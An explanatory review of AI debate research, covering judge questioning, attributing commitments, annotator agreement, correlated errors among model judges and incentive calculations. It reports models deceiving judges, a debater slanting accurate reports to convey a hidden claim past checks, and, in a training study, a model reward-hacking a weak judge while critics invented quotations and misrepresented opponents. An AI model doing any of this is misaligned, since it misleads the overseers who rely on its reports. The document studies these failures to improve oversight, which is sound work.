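In the OpenAI rules, the debaters question each other. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at New York University in which the judge could question them instead. People debated the meaning of science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Twelve of the 19 participants were on the university's debate team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. After the opening statements, the judge and the two debaters took turns. On each turn, the judge could ask questions, explain how they understood the debate, or tell a debater what they needed to prove. The judge also decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

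The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

| Who argued | Debate: judge right | Consultancy: judge right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

Judges could ask questions in both debate and consultancy, so questioning alone does not explain why they did better in debates between people. The main difference was that debates had an opponent. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes drew it out, but the judge had to guess what the consultant was hiding, while an opponent who has read the story already knows.

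The difference between 84% and 74% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added the consultancies partway through the study and the participants changed over time.

GPT-4 was a weaker debater than the humans. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for responding to its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters. It was also worse at deceiving judges. When it was a consultant for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, perhaps because they could catch it out, whereas dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Questioning may therefore work best on weak debaters, which are less likely to mislead judges anyway. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would withstand questions.

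Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In some debates the honest debater had misread the story, in others the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied, and in at least one the honest debater lied on purpose because it seemed a good tactic. So even a real contradiction is imperfect evidence about which answer is right.

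Judges made some mistakes because they ended the debate too early. They stopped after a single round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong, and as soon as they changed their mind in another 8%. The debaters then had no chance to correct the judge's latest interpretation. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. The extra round would also be an easy way to check attributions, if the judge used it to state what it took each debater to be claiming.

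*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a similar arrangement with GPT-4o, a later model. Two copies of the model argued over whether a claim was true, and a human judge could question either of them after each of three rounds. As in the earlier experiment, the debaters knew the full debate so far when they answered, so neither study tested questioning saved copies.

### Accurate answers that favour a hidden claim

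"Cross-examination" has a different meaning in much recent theoretical work. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for example, one debater carries out a computation, the other points to a single step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Each step has only one meaning, so nobody asks what a statement means.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debate of this kind and find that a debater can pass every check while slanting what the judge learns. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe with accurate evidence chosen to suggest neglect. The debate is not about the cause, so the opponent has no reason to challenge that suggestion, and the debater never commits itself to it.

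In their mathematical model, the first debater reports a probability at each step of a computation, and the second can accept or dispute the report. If the second disputes it, the judge estimates the probability independently and rules against the first debater if the report is off by at least 1/(4*d*). *d* is at least 150, and is larger when the final result is more sensitive to small errors. The first debater can add a tiny amount to every report if its hidden claim is true, and subtract the same amount if it is false. As long as this amount is below 1/(16*d*), an honest opponent will almost never have grounds for a dispute.

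With *d* at 150, that limit is 1/2400, so the debater might report 60.04% when the true figure is 60%. One such report reveals almost nothing, but the information builds up. Holland and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the amount added, until the transcript reveals most of what there is to learn. Ignoring constant factors, this would take several million steps with an addition of 1/2400. The result therefore shows that the loophole exists, but not that it would matter in a short debate. It also covers only what a reader could work out from the transcript. A human judge might notice nothing, or might be swayed much sooner by a few well-chosen facts about maintenance.

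As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the second debater dispute the average error over a run of recent steps. Small errors in the same direction add up, while random ones tend to cancel out, so a longer run exposes a smaller slant. In the example, a run of about 260 steps would be enough. With this check, a debater that reports without a slant wins at least 60% of the time when it should win, and one with a detectable slant wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and a debater could still slant its reports by less than the check can detect.

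A debate in English could have a similar rule. The opponent could object to a pattern in the debater's evidence without having to show that any of it is false. For example, the debater might 
give four facts about missed repairs in a debate that isn't about what caused the damage. The judge could then ask whether the debater claims that neglect caused it. If the debater says yes, it has to defend the claim, and if it says no, the judge knows to disregard the suggestion.

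### Clarification and evidence

A judge can learn from a clear answer what a debater is committed to, but the answer isn't evidence that the commitment is true. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds this distinction into a method for a person questioning a single model, without an opponent. The person can ask for clarification at any time, but a check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it.

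In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. The organiser first lists everything that must hold for the claim to be true, then picks items at random and checks them against the records. If the schedule gives one speaker a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, that item fails no matter how the model explains it. The organiser rejects the claim if any checked item fails, and accepts it once the passes provide enough evidence to meet a threshold set in advance.

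Suppose each check, when carried out correctly, exposes a false claim half the time, and the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting one. If the organiser never makes a mistake, five checks are enough, since 0.5^5 is about 3%. If the organiser carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, a false claim may pass a check up to 55% of the time, so six checks are needed. But each extra check also makes it more likely that a true claim fails by mistake. Over six checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls to 0.9^6, or about 53%, even if the model always answers well.

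Cross-examination involves the same trade-off, because more questions make the opponent more likely to catch a debater that keeps changing its meaning, but also make an honest debater more likely to slip. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by setting the number of checks and the standard of evidence before the questioning starts. A debate could likewise fix how many times the opponent may ask a question and how many conflicting answers count as a contradiction.

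The method is harder to apply to a question such as whether a bridge is safe. Nobody can list everything that must hold for the bridge to be safe and then draw items at random, and a judge often can't say how likely a false claim is to survive a given question. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, with a second model in place of the human questioner. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. When the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of its defences. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a human judge would carry out the checks.

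## Checking an attribution against the transcript and other readers

Questioning a debater takes time, and the debater may shape its answers to influence the verdict. A judge can also check an attribution without further questioning, by consulting the finished transcript, a language model or other readers.

### Tracing a claim to a passage

In the simplest check, the judge takes a claim from a debater's commitment store and looks for a passage by that debater that supports attributing it. The judge should record the passage, its turn number, and whether it states, entails, presupposes or suggests the claim, or contains an argument that depends on it. If nobody can find such a passage, the judge deletes the claim.

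This check would expose an opponent's paraphrase that had been entered in the store. The words "this bridge can carry anything" occur only in the opponent's turn, while the defender wrote "safe for ordinary traffic". Software can confirm that a quotation is exact, as it did for Khan and colleagues, but an exact quotation may not support the claim. For example, a careless judge could cite "The bridge passed its inspection last year" as the source of "Inspectors tested the bridge with loaded lorries." The judge will also miss a later withdrawal unless they read to the end of the debate.

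### Testing for entailment

A language model can check whether the passage entails the claim. It receives the passage, some context and the claim, and answers "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". It should label the claim about loaded lorries "neutral", which would show that the cited passage doesn't support it.

The model should also answer "neutral" for anything the debater only suggested and for most unstated premises. That label means the judge needs other grounds for the attribution, not that the attribution is wrong. The test can also miss errors caused by leaving out context. Suppose the defender wrote "Yes, it is safe" in reply to a question about pedestrians. If the judge leaves out the question, the model may accept a claim about all traffic.

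Models are still unreliable at this task when the sentences are hard. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 pairs of sentences. A hundred people labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on, so the models would probably do better on plainer sentences. On an easier collection, the best model was wrong 16% of the time.

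When all nine models got a pair wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5% of all pairs. This tendency is worrying for debate because a judge that shared it would accuse consistent debaters of contradicting themselves.

### Taking the premise away

For the removal test, a reader takes one premise out of the reconstructed argument and decides whether the remaining reasons support the conclusion just as well. If they do, the argument doesn't need that premise. The table applies all three checks to the defender's sentence "The bridge is safe to cross because it passed its inspection last year."

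| Claim attributed to the defender | Source in the sentence | Does the sentence entail it? | The argument without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody inspected the bridge last year | "its inspection last year" | Yes | Fails |
| The old bridge upstream also passed | None | No | Unchanged |
| Nothing has seriously damaged the bridge since | "because" | No | Weaker |
| Every bridge that passed within the past year is safe | "because" | No | Weaker |

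The removal test gives the same results for the last two claims, although the defender would probably accept the claim about damage and reject the general rule. This means the test can't detect exaggeration. The reader can check for it by replacing the general rule with something weaker, such as "inspections rarely miss serious defects". If the argument works about as well, the judge has no good reason to attribute the stronger version.

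Readers may also put a missing premise back without noticing. Someone who assumes that nothing has happened to the bridge will find the argument just as convincing without that premise. Denying the premise is safer than deleting it, which here means asking whether the argument would still work if a ship had struck the bridge.

If the defender gives two independent arguments, the conclusion may still follow when any one premise is removed, so the reader should test each argument separately.

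### Rewording the transcript

In a rewording test, the judge makes attributions from the original transcript and then from a paraphrase, or from a copy with the debaters' names swapped. The test produces a list of the attributions that changed. If a judge holds "Debater A" but not "Debater B" to the general rule for the same words, the name has influenced the attribution.

Language models do respond to such irrelevant features. When Kohli's nine models compared pairs of chatbot answers, all of them tended to favour the first answer, despite instructions meant to prevent this. Reversing the order of the answers would reveal this bias.

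Someone has to check the paraphrase too, because it can change what the debater is committed to. For example, if a paraphrase of "The cables are rusty again" leaves out "again", it no longer presupposes that the cables were rusty before. A judge who attributes that commitment to the debater after reading the original, but drops it after reading the paraphrase, has read both versions correctly.

The test misses any error that doesn't depend on the wording. If the judge believes that every inspection includes a test with loaded lorries, she will add that claim to any version of the transcript. Kohli's results show how stable errors can be. Rewording the instructions, or listing the three labels in reverse order, raised the accuracy of the models' majority vote only from 72.0% to between 72.5% and 72.9%. But this experiment changed the instructions, not the sentences, so it is only indirect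 evidence about paraphrased debates.

### Reading what a speaker implies

Models have more trouble with conversational implicature than people do. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) reports that people recognised 91% of the implicatures in examples written for the test, while the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, recognised 81%. On naturally occurring examples, people recognised 78% and the best model 60%. In *DRInQ* (2026), most of the twelve models scored around 60%, while people averaged 89%.

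Results depend heavily on the examples. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that the older models GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to human interpretations on prompts written for that study. Some models in the 2026 work on belief updates also matched people on inferences from "some" to "not all". But two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, got every one of these items right even without being given the speaker's sentence, so they may have been relying on what speakers usually mean.

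To test whether a debate judge's attribution comes from a particular sentence of the defender's, a designer could hide that sentence and ask the judge again what the defender is committed to. If the judge still makes the same attribution, the sentence was probably not its source.

Two recent studies, *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) and *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), examine difficult cases of presupposition. The second is about the proviso problem. From "If Theo is tired, his wife will drive", people conclude that Theo has a wife, whereas some theories predict only that he has a wife if he is tired. A score on such sentences would not show how well a model finds ordinary presuppositions in a long debate. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the model that misread a witness's "no" failed on a much simpler presupposition.

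### Two readers and one hundred attributions

Another way to check attributions is to give the transcript to a second reader who hasn't seen the first reader's decisions. Suppose the two readers consider the same 100 possible attributions, and each marks 70 as commitments.

| | Second reader: commitment | Second reader: not a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader: commitment** | 60 | 10 |
| **First reader: not a commitment** | 10 | 20 |

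They agree on 80 of the 100. But two people who each marked 70 at random would also agree quite often. Both would say "commitment" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would say "not a commitment" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The readers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each had marked 90 of the 100 as commitments and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.82 and kappa about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. A report that gives only "80% agreement" therefore doesn't show whether the readers agreed more often than they would have by chance.

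For comparison, *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (2020) reports an agreement of 0.61 (kappa) between annotators who wrote down what people asserted in the 2016 US presidential debates and in online comments about them. The annotators had to interpret questions and reported speech but not supply whole missing premises.

The judge can recheck the 20 attributions on which the readers disagree. The 80 agreements are harder to interpret, because kappa measures consistency rather than accuracy. If both readers wrongly think that "inspection" means a test with loaded lorries, they may make the same 15 mistakes, and all 15 will count as agreements.

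### Models that agree and are wrong

Shared mistakes are common when all the readers are language models. Kohli's nine models came from seven families, yet all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong.

Kohli estimates how many independent judges such a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the formula is

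*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The formula gives about 2.2 independent judges for a panel of nine with a correlation of 0.391, and 5.8 for ten human labels per pair. The human figure may be too high, because Kohli drew the labels from pooled results and treated the annotators as interchangeable. The formula also measures only how much independent information a panel provides, not how often its majority will be right.

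Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

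Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models. But in Kohli's test the difference between families was small, and the two models with the most similar errors came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, which raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies.

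Similar training is an obvious explanation, though these experiments don't prove it. Models that have learned from much of the same text may have learned the same false idea of what a bridge inspection involves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors across two kinds of automated judge. It suggests several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but could not separate them. All these studies tested tasks other than attributing commitments in a debate, but they still give a designer good reason to include human readers and not to accept an attribution just because several models agree on it.

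### Missing premises in political tweets

Human readers often disagree about unstated premises, even after careful training. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, studied this with 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and immigration. In one example from their guidelines, a woman doesn't want the vaccine because she wants to have babies one day. Her unstated premise is that the vaccine causes infertility.

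The annotation had three steps:

1. The annotator decided whether the tweet left out a premise, a conclusion or neither.
2. The annotator divided the argument into premises and a conclusion, and marked the missing part.
3. The annotator wrote out the missing part and an if-then statement of the reasoning, based on an argumentation scheme.

Pastor and Oostdijk checked that nothing was missing from a completed argument by requiring it to entail its conclusion. They warn that a complete reconstruction may still misread the text. They counted a missing part only if it took a stance on one of the two topics. A debate judge could not copy that rule, because a neutral assumption, such as that the bridge has not been damaged since its inspection, may decide the debate.

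At least three of the five annotators worked independently on each tweet. Two other people, called validators, then reviewed each tweet with the earlier annotations in front of them. The annotators managed only about 7.5 tweets an hour and said that the quality of their work fell after two hours. By comparison, judges in the early OpenAI debates were meant to have ten minutes for a whole debate.

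The annotators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.516 on whether anything was missing, and 0.453 when they also had to say whether the missing part was a premise or a conclusion. On the second question, agreement ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of tweets, although the guidelines were the same. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of this variation to which annotators worked on which batch. An agreement score for debate judges would also depend on who the judges were.

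These figures don't capture all the disagreement. One tweet accused the authorities of using false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children. One annotator supplied the premise that using such data is an outrage, another supplied a premise about a political agenda of control, and a third thought no premise was missing. The first two chose the same label, but an opponent would need different evidence to refute each of their premises.

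#### What models learned from the tweets

Pastor and Oostdijk trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect whether a tweet had a missing part. On 149 new tweets, its macro-F1 score was 0.647 when trained on each tweet's majority label and 0.676 when trained on estimated probabilities that preserved the annotators' disagreement. The two training methods also differed in other ways, so the gain may not come only from preserving the disagreement.

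In a follow-up paper, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) found that scores stayed near 0.67 whatever they tried. Increasing the training set from 300 tweets to 1,334 changed the score by less than two points. The models learned to recognise arguments with explicit structure but often missed those whose links readers had to infer. Even when every reader had found a missing part, one of the models assigned a probability only slightly above 50% that a part was missing.

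Pastor and Oostdijk suggest that the task itself limits the model's performance, because readers disagreed about 37% of the tweets. That is plausible, but a much larger model might do better. They also trained a version to predict how the votes on each tweet would split. Its macro-F1 was about the same, at 0.675, but its probabilities matched the votes far more closely. A debate judge could use such a model to find attributions on which readers are likely to disagree.

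### Earlier collections of unstated premises

Readers differ even more when they have no guidelines. In *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, Boltužić and Šnajder (2016) asked three annotators to write the premises leading from one claim to the other in 500 pairs of claims about marijuana, abortion, gay rights and Barack Obama. The annotators wrote an average of 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises per pair, and their sets of premises shared only about 32% of their words.

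This overlap probably understates their agreement, because people can express the same premise in different words. But some differences were real. One annotator wrote six premises to connect a remark about paranoia and world war to the claim that legalising marijuana causes crime, while another wrote one. Boltužić and Šnajder acknowledge that the original writers might have accepted different premises from those the annotators supplied.

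*Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) attributes much of this variation to the lack of instructions. It also questions the opposite approach of allowing only one added sentence, since some gaps need more than one.

The single-sentence approach comes from *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the ARCT collection that Feng and Hunter later used. One argument in the collection is that declawing cats should be illegal because they need their claws for defence. Crowdworkers first looked for a premise that would make this reason support the opposite conclusion, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". They then changed the premise as little as possible so that the reason supported the original conclusion, which gave "most house cats face enemies". Other workers checked that only one of the two premises fitted the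 argument.

This produced 1,970 arguments, each with one right and one wrong premise. People picked the right one 79.8% of the time, and those with extensive training in reasoning did so 90.9% of the time. The best model at the time scored 56%. Choosing between two premises is far easier than writing one, and a guess is right half the time, so these scores aren't directly comparable to a 32% overlap. Habernal and colleagues measured agreement on some of the earlier steps, such as identifying the writer's stance, but not on the premises themselves.

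### What could count as the right answer

To measure a judge's accuracy, a researcher needs to know which attributions are correct. Asking the debater to confirm an attribution helps, especially if the question goes to a saved copy that hasn't seen the opponent's next reply. But a model may accept any sensible premise someone offers it, even one its argument didn't use.

A group of experts could decide instead. This would work well for entailments, but the tweets show how much the result could depend on the choice of experts. Discussion might also create a consensus that wasn't there before. In Pastor and Oostdijk's study, validators who could see the earlier annotations moved some disputed tweets towards a majority label. Pastor and Oostdijk do not treat this as evidence that the majority was right.

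The third option is to build debates from a known list of premises. A researcher could give a debater five premises for the bridge's safety and tell it to state two and rely on the other three without stating them. The judge, who hasn't seen the list, would try to identify the three unstated premises. If the judge names four premises and only two of them are among those three, it has missed one and wrongly added two. The researcher can then count over-attribution and under-attribution separately, which a verdict on the bridge's safety would not allow.

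The AI debate experiments by Khan, Michael, Carro, Liu and their colleagues did not test judges against a known list of unstated premises, so they can't show how accurately judges recover them. Another study may have done so.

The premises people choose to leave out may differ from those removed from a finished text. Pastor and Oostdijk describe about 40,000 examples that Stahl and colleagues made in 2023 by automatically deleting parts of learners' essays. The missing text is known exactly, but the writers had chosen to state it.

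A debater might also ignore its instructions and write an argument that depends on premises other than the listed ones. Before using the debate, the researcher could have several readers apply the removal test to each listed premise and discard the argument if it works just as well without one of them. Readers could also check whether the argument needs any unlisted premise the judge names. If they think it does, the list is incomplete, and the researcher should not count the judge's answer as over-attribution.

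## How rules of attribution affect verdicts and training

Even a judge who could always tell what a debater had stated, implied and assumed would need a rule about which of these can make the debater lose. The rule also affects training. If verdicts serve as the reward, models will learn to put their false claims wherever the judge doesn't count them.

### Three rules

The narrowest rule holds debaters only to what they stated. The defender said that the council had spent two million pounds on the bridge since its inspection. When the opponent reveals that the money paid for lighting, the defender loses only the support that the remark gave and can try another suggestion in its next turn. A debater trained to win under this rule would learn to state truths and imply falsehoods. The judge would rarely hold an honest debater to something it didn't mean, but the honest debater would have to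 spend its turns answering suggestions that its opponent can make without penalty.

A wider rule also holds debaters to what they imply. Under this rule, the remark about the two million pounds counts as a false claim that the council repaired the bridge. A debater would learn to make fainter suggestions, which are easier to deny, or to rely on a false premise without hinting at it. It would also learn to find damaging implications in its opponent's sentences. An honest debater would have to use some of its words to rule out things it never meant, and would lose some debates because the judge saw an implication that wasn't there.

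The widest rule also commits a debater to the unstated premises of its arguments, unless it disowns them when asked. A defender who argues that the bridge is safe because it passed inspection last year is then also committed to the assumption that nothing has damaged it since. If the defender disowns that assumption, the judge should stop counting the inspection as a reason to cross today until the defender supplies another premise connecting the two. Otherwise debaters would learn to disown every unstated premise. Even with this safeguard, they would learn to pick whichever premise was easiest to defend when asked, which is a reason to put the question to a copy of the debater saved when it made the argument.

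If someone had to ask a debater about a premise before the judge could count it against the debater, an honest debater would use turns answering questions and might occasionally give a careless answer. It would do much worse if nobody had to ask, because the judge could then hold it to premises it would have rejected at once. The widest rule therefore seems the best of the three only with this requirement. These predictions are based on incentives alone, since the training studies described below did not compare rules of attribution.

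### When a false implication pays

A calculation shows how often a judge must attribute false implications to discourage them. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose a false implication raises a debater's chance of winning by 0.30 if the judge doesn't attribute it to the debater, and lowers it by 0.60 if the judge does. If the judge attributes it with probability *a*, the average change in the debater's chance of winning is

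0.30 × (1 − *a*) − 0.60 × *a* = 0.30 − 0.90 × *a*

The false implication raises the debater's chance of winning whenever the attribution rate *a* is below one third. It adds 0.21 at a rate of 10% and subtracts 0.15 at 50%. If the judge holds debaters only to what they stated, the loss of 0.60 never happens, so false implications always help the debater.

The calculation assumes that the opponent can disprove every attributed implication. If the opponent succeeds only 60% of the time, and the implication otherwise still helps the debater, the judge must attribute it more than about 56% of the time for it to hurt the debater on average.

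A judge could reach that rate by reading more into every statement, but would then make more wrongful attributions. Suppose an honest debater can write a plain sentence that raises its chance of winning by 0.15 if the judge reads it correctly, but lowers it by 0.60 if the judge reads a false claim into it. A hedged version, which the judge never misreads, raises the chance by only 0.05. The hedged version is better if the judge misreads the plain one more than about 13% of the time. Above 20%, even omitting the plain sentence is better than including it.

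The table compares a lenient judge with a strict one. The last three columns show the average change in the chance of winning.

| Judge | False implications attributed | Plain honest sentences misread | False implication | Plain honest sentence | Hedged honest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25% | 5% | +0.075 | +0.113 | +0.050 |
| Strict | 50% | 15% | −0.150 | +0.038 | +0.050 |

Under the strict judge, debaters don't gain from false implications, but honest debaters learn to hedge. Hedging is bad for the judge too, because a hedged sentence offers less to check. Asking debaters what they meant before attributing a commitment to them would help if it prevented most of the misreadings. If the strict judge misread only 2% of plain sentences, a plain sentence would again be worth much more than a hedged one (0.135 against 0.050).

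### Retraction, refusal and concession

The effect rules that Prakken lists specify how retracting or conceding a claim changes a commitment store, but not how it should affect a debater's chance of winning.

When a debater retracts a claim, the judge should stop counting the claim and anything that rests on it, but keep a record that the debater made it. The penalty should be small if the opponent has not yet challenged the claim, and about as large as the penalty for being refuted if the opponent has already shown that it is false. If retracting always carried the full penalty, debaters would have no reason to admit a mistake. But a penalty that was always small would do little to deter false claims. In the calculation above, reducing the loss from 0.60 to 0.10 would make a false implication worth the risk at any attribution rate below 75%.

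A refusal to answer commits the debater to neither answer, and the judge should not treat it as a confession. An honest defender may not know whether a ship struck the bridge in March. It should be able to say so and lose only the support that a firm answer would have given its argument. If the judge punished "I don't know" more heavily than a wrong guess, debaters would learn to guess. A debater that refuses because the question presupposes something false should lose nothing if it identifies the false presupposition.

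A concession should bind the debater who makes it, but it is weak evidence that the conceded claim is true. Under the OpenAI debate rules, a debater could concede an objection, which then became part of its own argument, or challenge it and risk having the next round decide the matter. If nobody challenged any objection, judges were to assume that a debate would probably have led them to accept each one. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this assumption was wrong. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and its opponent raises a false objection on a side issue. If conceding would leave that chance unchanged, the honest debater does better to concede the false objection unless it is more than 90% sure of winning the round about it.

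Debaters in a zero-sum game also have little reason to concede the main question. Ethan Elasky, who studies AI debate, wrote that when one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, concessions make no sense unless the critic gets some reward for them. He was commenting on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post that compares AI debate with American school and college debating.

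The post is mainly about critics that learned to save their best objection for the last turn, when nobody could reply. American policy debate forbids new arguments in the closing speeches. Elasky suggested a similar rule for AI debate, requiring a debater to make each argument in its first speech or in direct response to something new. The judge could apply the same rule to attributions and ignore any account of what the other debater "really meant" that first appears in the final turn. Policy debaters speak at around 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. Models would have a similar incentive to make as many claims as possible if the judge treated every unanswered claim as a concession.

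### Assuming that one debater is honest

Under the OpenAI rules, judges had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misled them. A debater should therefore lose if the judge found compelling evidence that it had lied or misled, and the judge could accept any claim both debaters agreed on. Barnes and colleagues thought looking for a lie would often be much easier than weighing two whole arguments.

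They knew the assumption could be false, but argued that this would not matter if both debaters played optimally. Suppose the judge prefers an honest debater more than half the time, whatever dishonest strategy the opponent uses. If both debaters are dishonest, at least one of them wins no more than half its debates and would do better by becoming honest. Only honest play is stable, so it doesn't matter how the judge decides between two dishonest debaters.

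This reasoning covers every dishonest strategy, including those that use only implied falsehoods. If the judge overlooks false implications, or often reads falsehoods into an honest debater's words, honesty may win less than half the time against some dishonest strategy. The argument for the assumption therefore depends on the judge attributing commitments with reasonable accuracy.

Barnes and colleagues worried more about training, where debaters don't start out playing optimally. If both debaters lie often, a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give neither a reason to lie less, and the models may never learn an honest strategy that wins.

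A reader of their report replied that debaters would get some reward for lying less. If debates end when the judge catches a lie, the debater who lies more blatantly will usually be caught first. Suppose the judge catches one debater in a lie in 20% of turns and the other in 10%, and the debate continues if both are caught in the same turn. The second debater then wins about 69% of the time. The reader added that this depends on how judges treat lies about minor points, because a debater in trouble will argue that the point is irrelevant.

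This reward also favours lies that are harder to catch, since a debater could halve its rate of detected lies by implying the falsehoods it used to state. A judge could instead reduce the debater's credit according to how much its argument depended on the false claim, whether stated or implied. A partly honest debater would then receive some of the reward. This approach would also suit debates like those Michael and colleagues ran, where judges sometimes caught an honest debater in a falsehood and wrongly ruled against its answer.

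### Judges who take the critic's word

The critic's account of an answer helps only if the judge checks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how well weaker models could judge stronger ones on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, consultancy, had no critic.

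The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, averaged here over correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves, according to a review of their written reasoning.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
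| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, mainly by cutting their rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. The first of these gains is less certain, because it shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two judges often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Their critics were also no better than the judges at recognising correct solutions, and with only five judge-critic pairs, Elasky and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics problems and reported that debate helped when the judge was above a certain level of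 capability.

A judge that accepts a critic's opinion without checking it may also accept the critic's account of what the proposer claimed. The study did not test this. It measured only the accuracy of the verdicts and did not train any model on them.

### What debaters learn

Debaters can adapt to a judge through training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when models trained on debates that required the models to defend assigned answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instead let the model choose its own answer and measured whether its answers improved.

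A team at Google DeepMind trained a model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward rose with how often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose with how often the judge rejected the solution. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not change during training.

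Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy slightly and kept accuracy near that peak for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on a weak model's judgments and training on the correct answers.

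Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues found that critics learned the same adversarial behaviour whether their instructions asked for honesty or for the strongest case against the solution. Telling debaters not to mislead the judge would therefore probably have little lasting effect if training still rewarded them for doing so.

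The critic learned to point out steps that the solution had skipped, which was useful, and to quibble over ambiguities, such as whether a problem concerned real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the other player had misread the problem. The judge often believed it. This is direct evidence that training can reward a debater for false attributions. Software that checks quotations, like that used by Khan and colleagues, should stop invented quotations but not misleading paraphrases.

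Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more accurate and brought the model's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a reply gave no advantage. Elasky and colleagues also found that replies made no difference, but they did not train the debaters. A right of reply may matter most when a critic has learned to misrepresent its opponent and the judge can't detect this alone.

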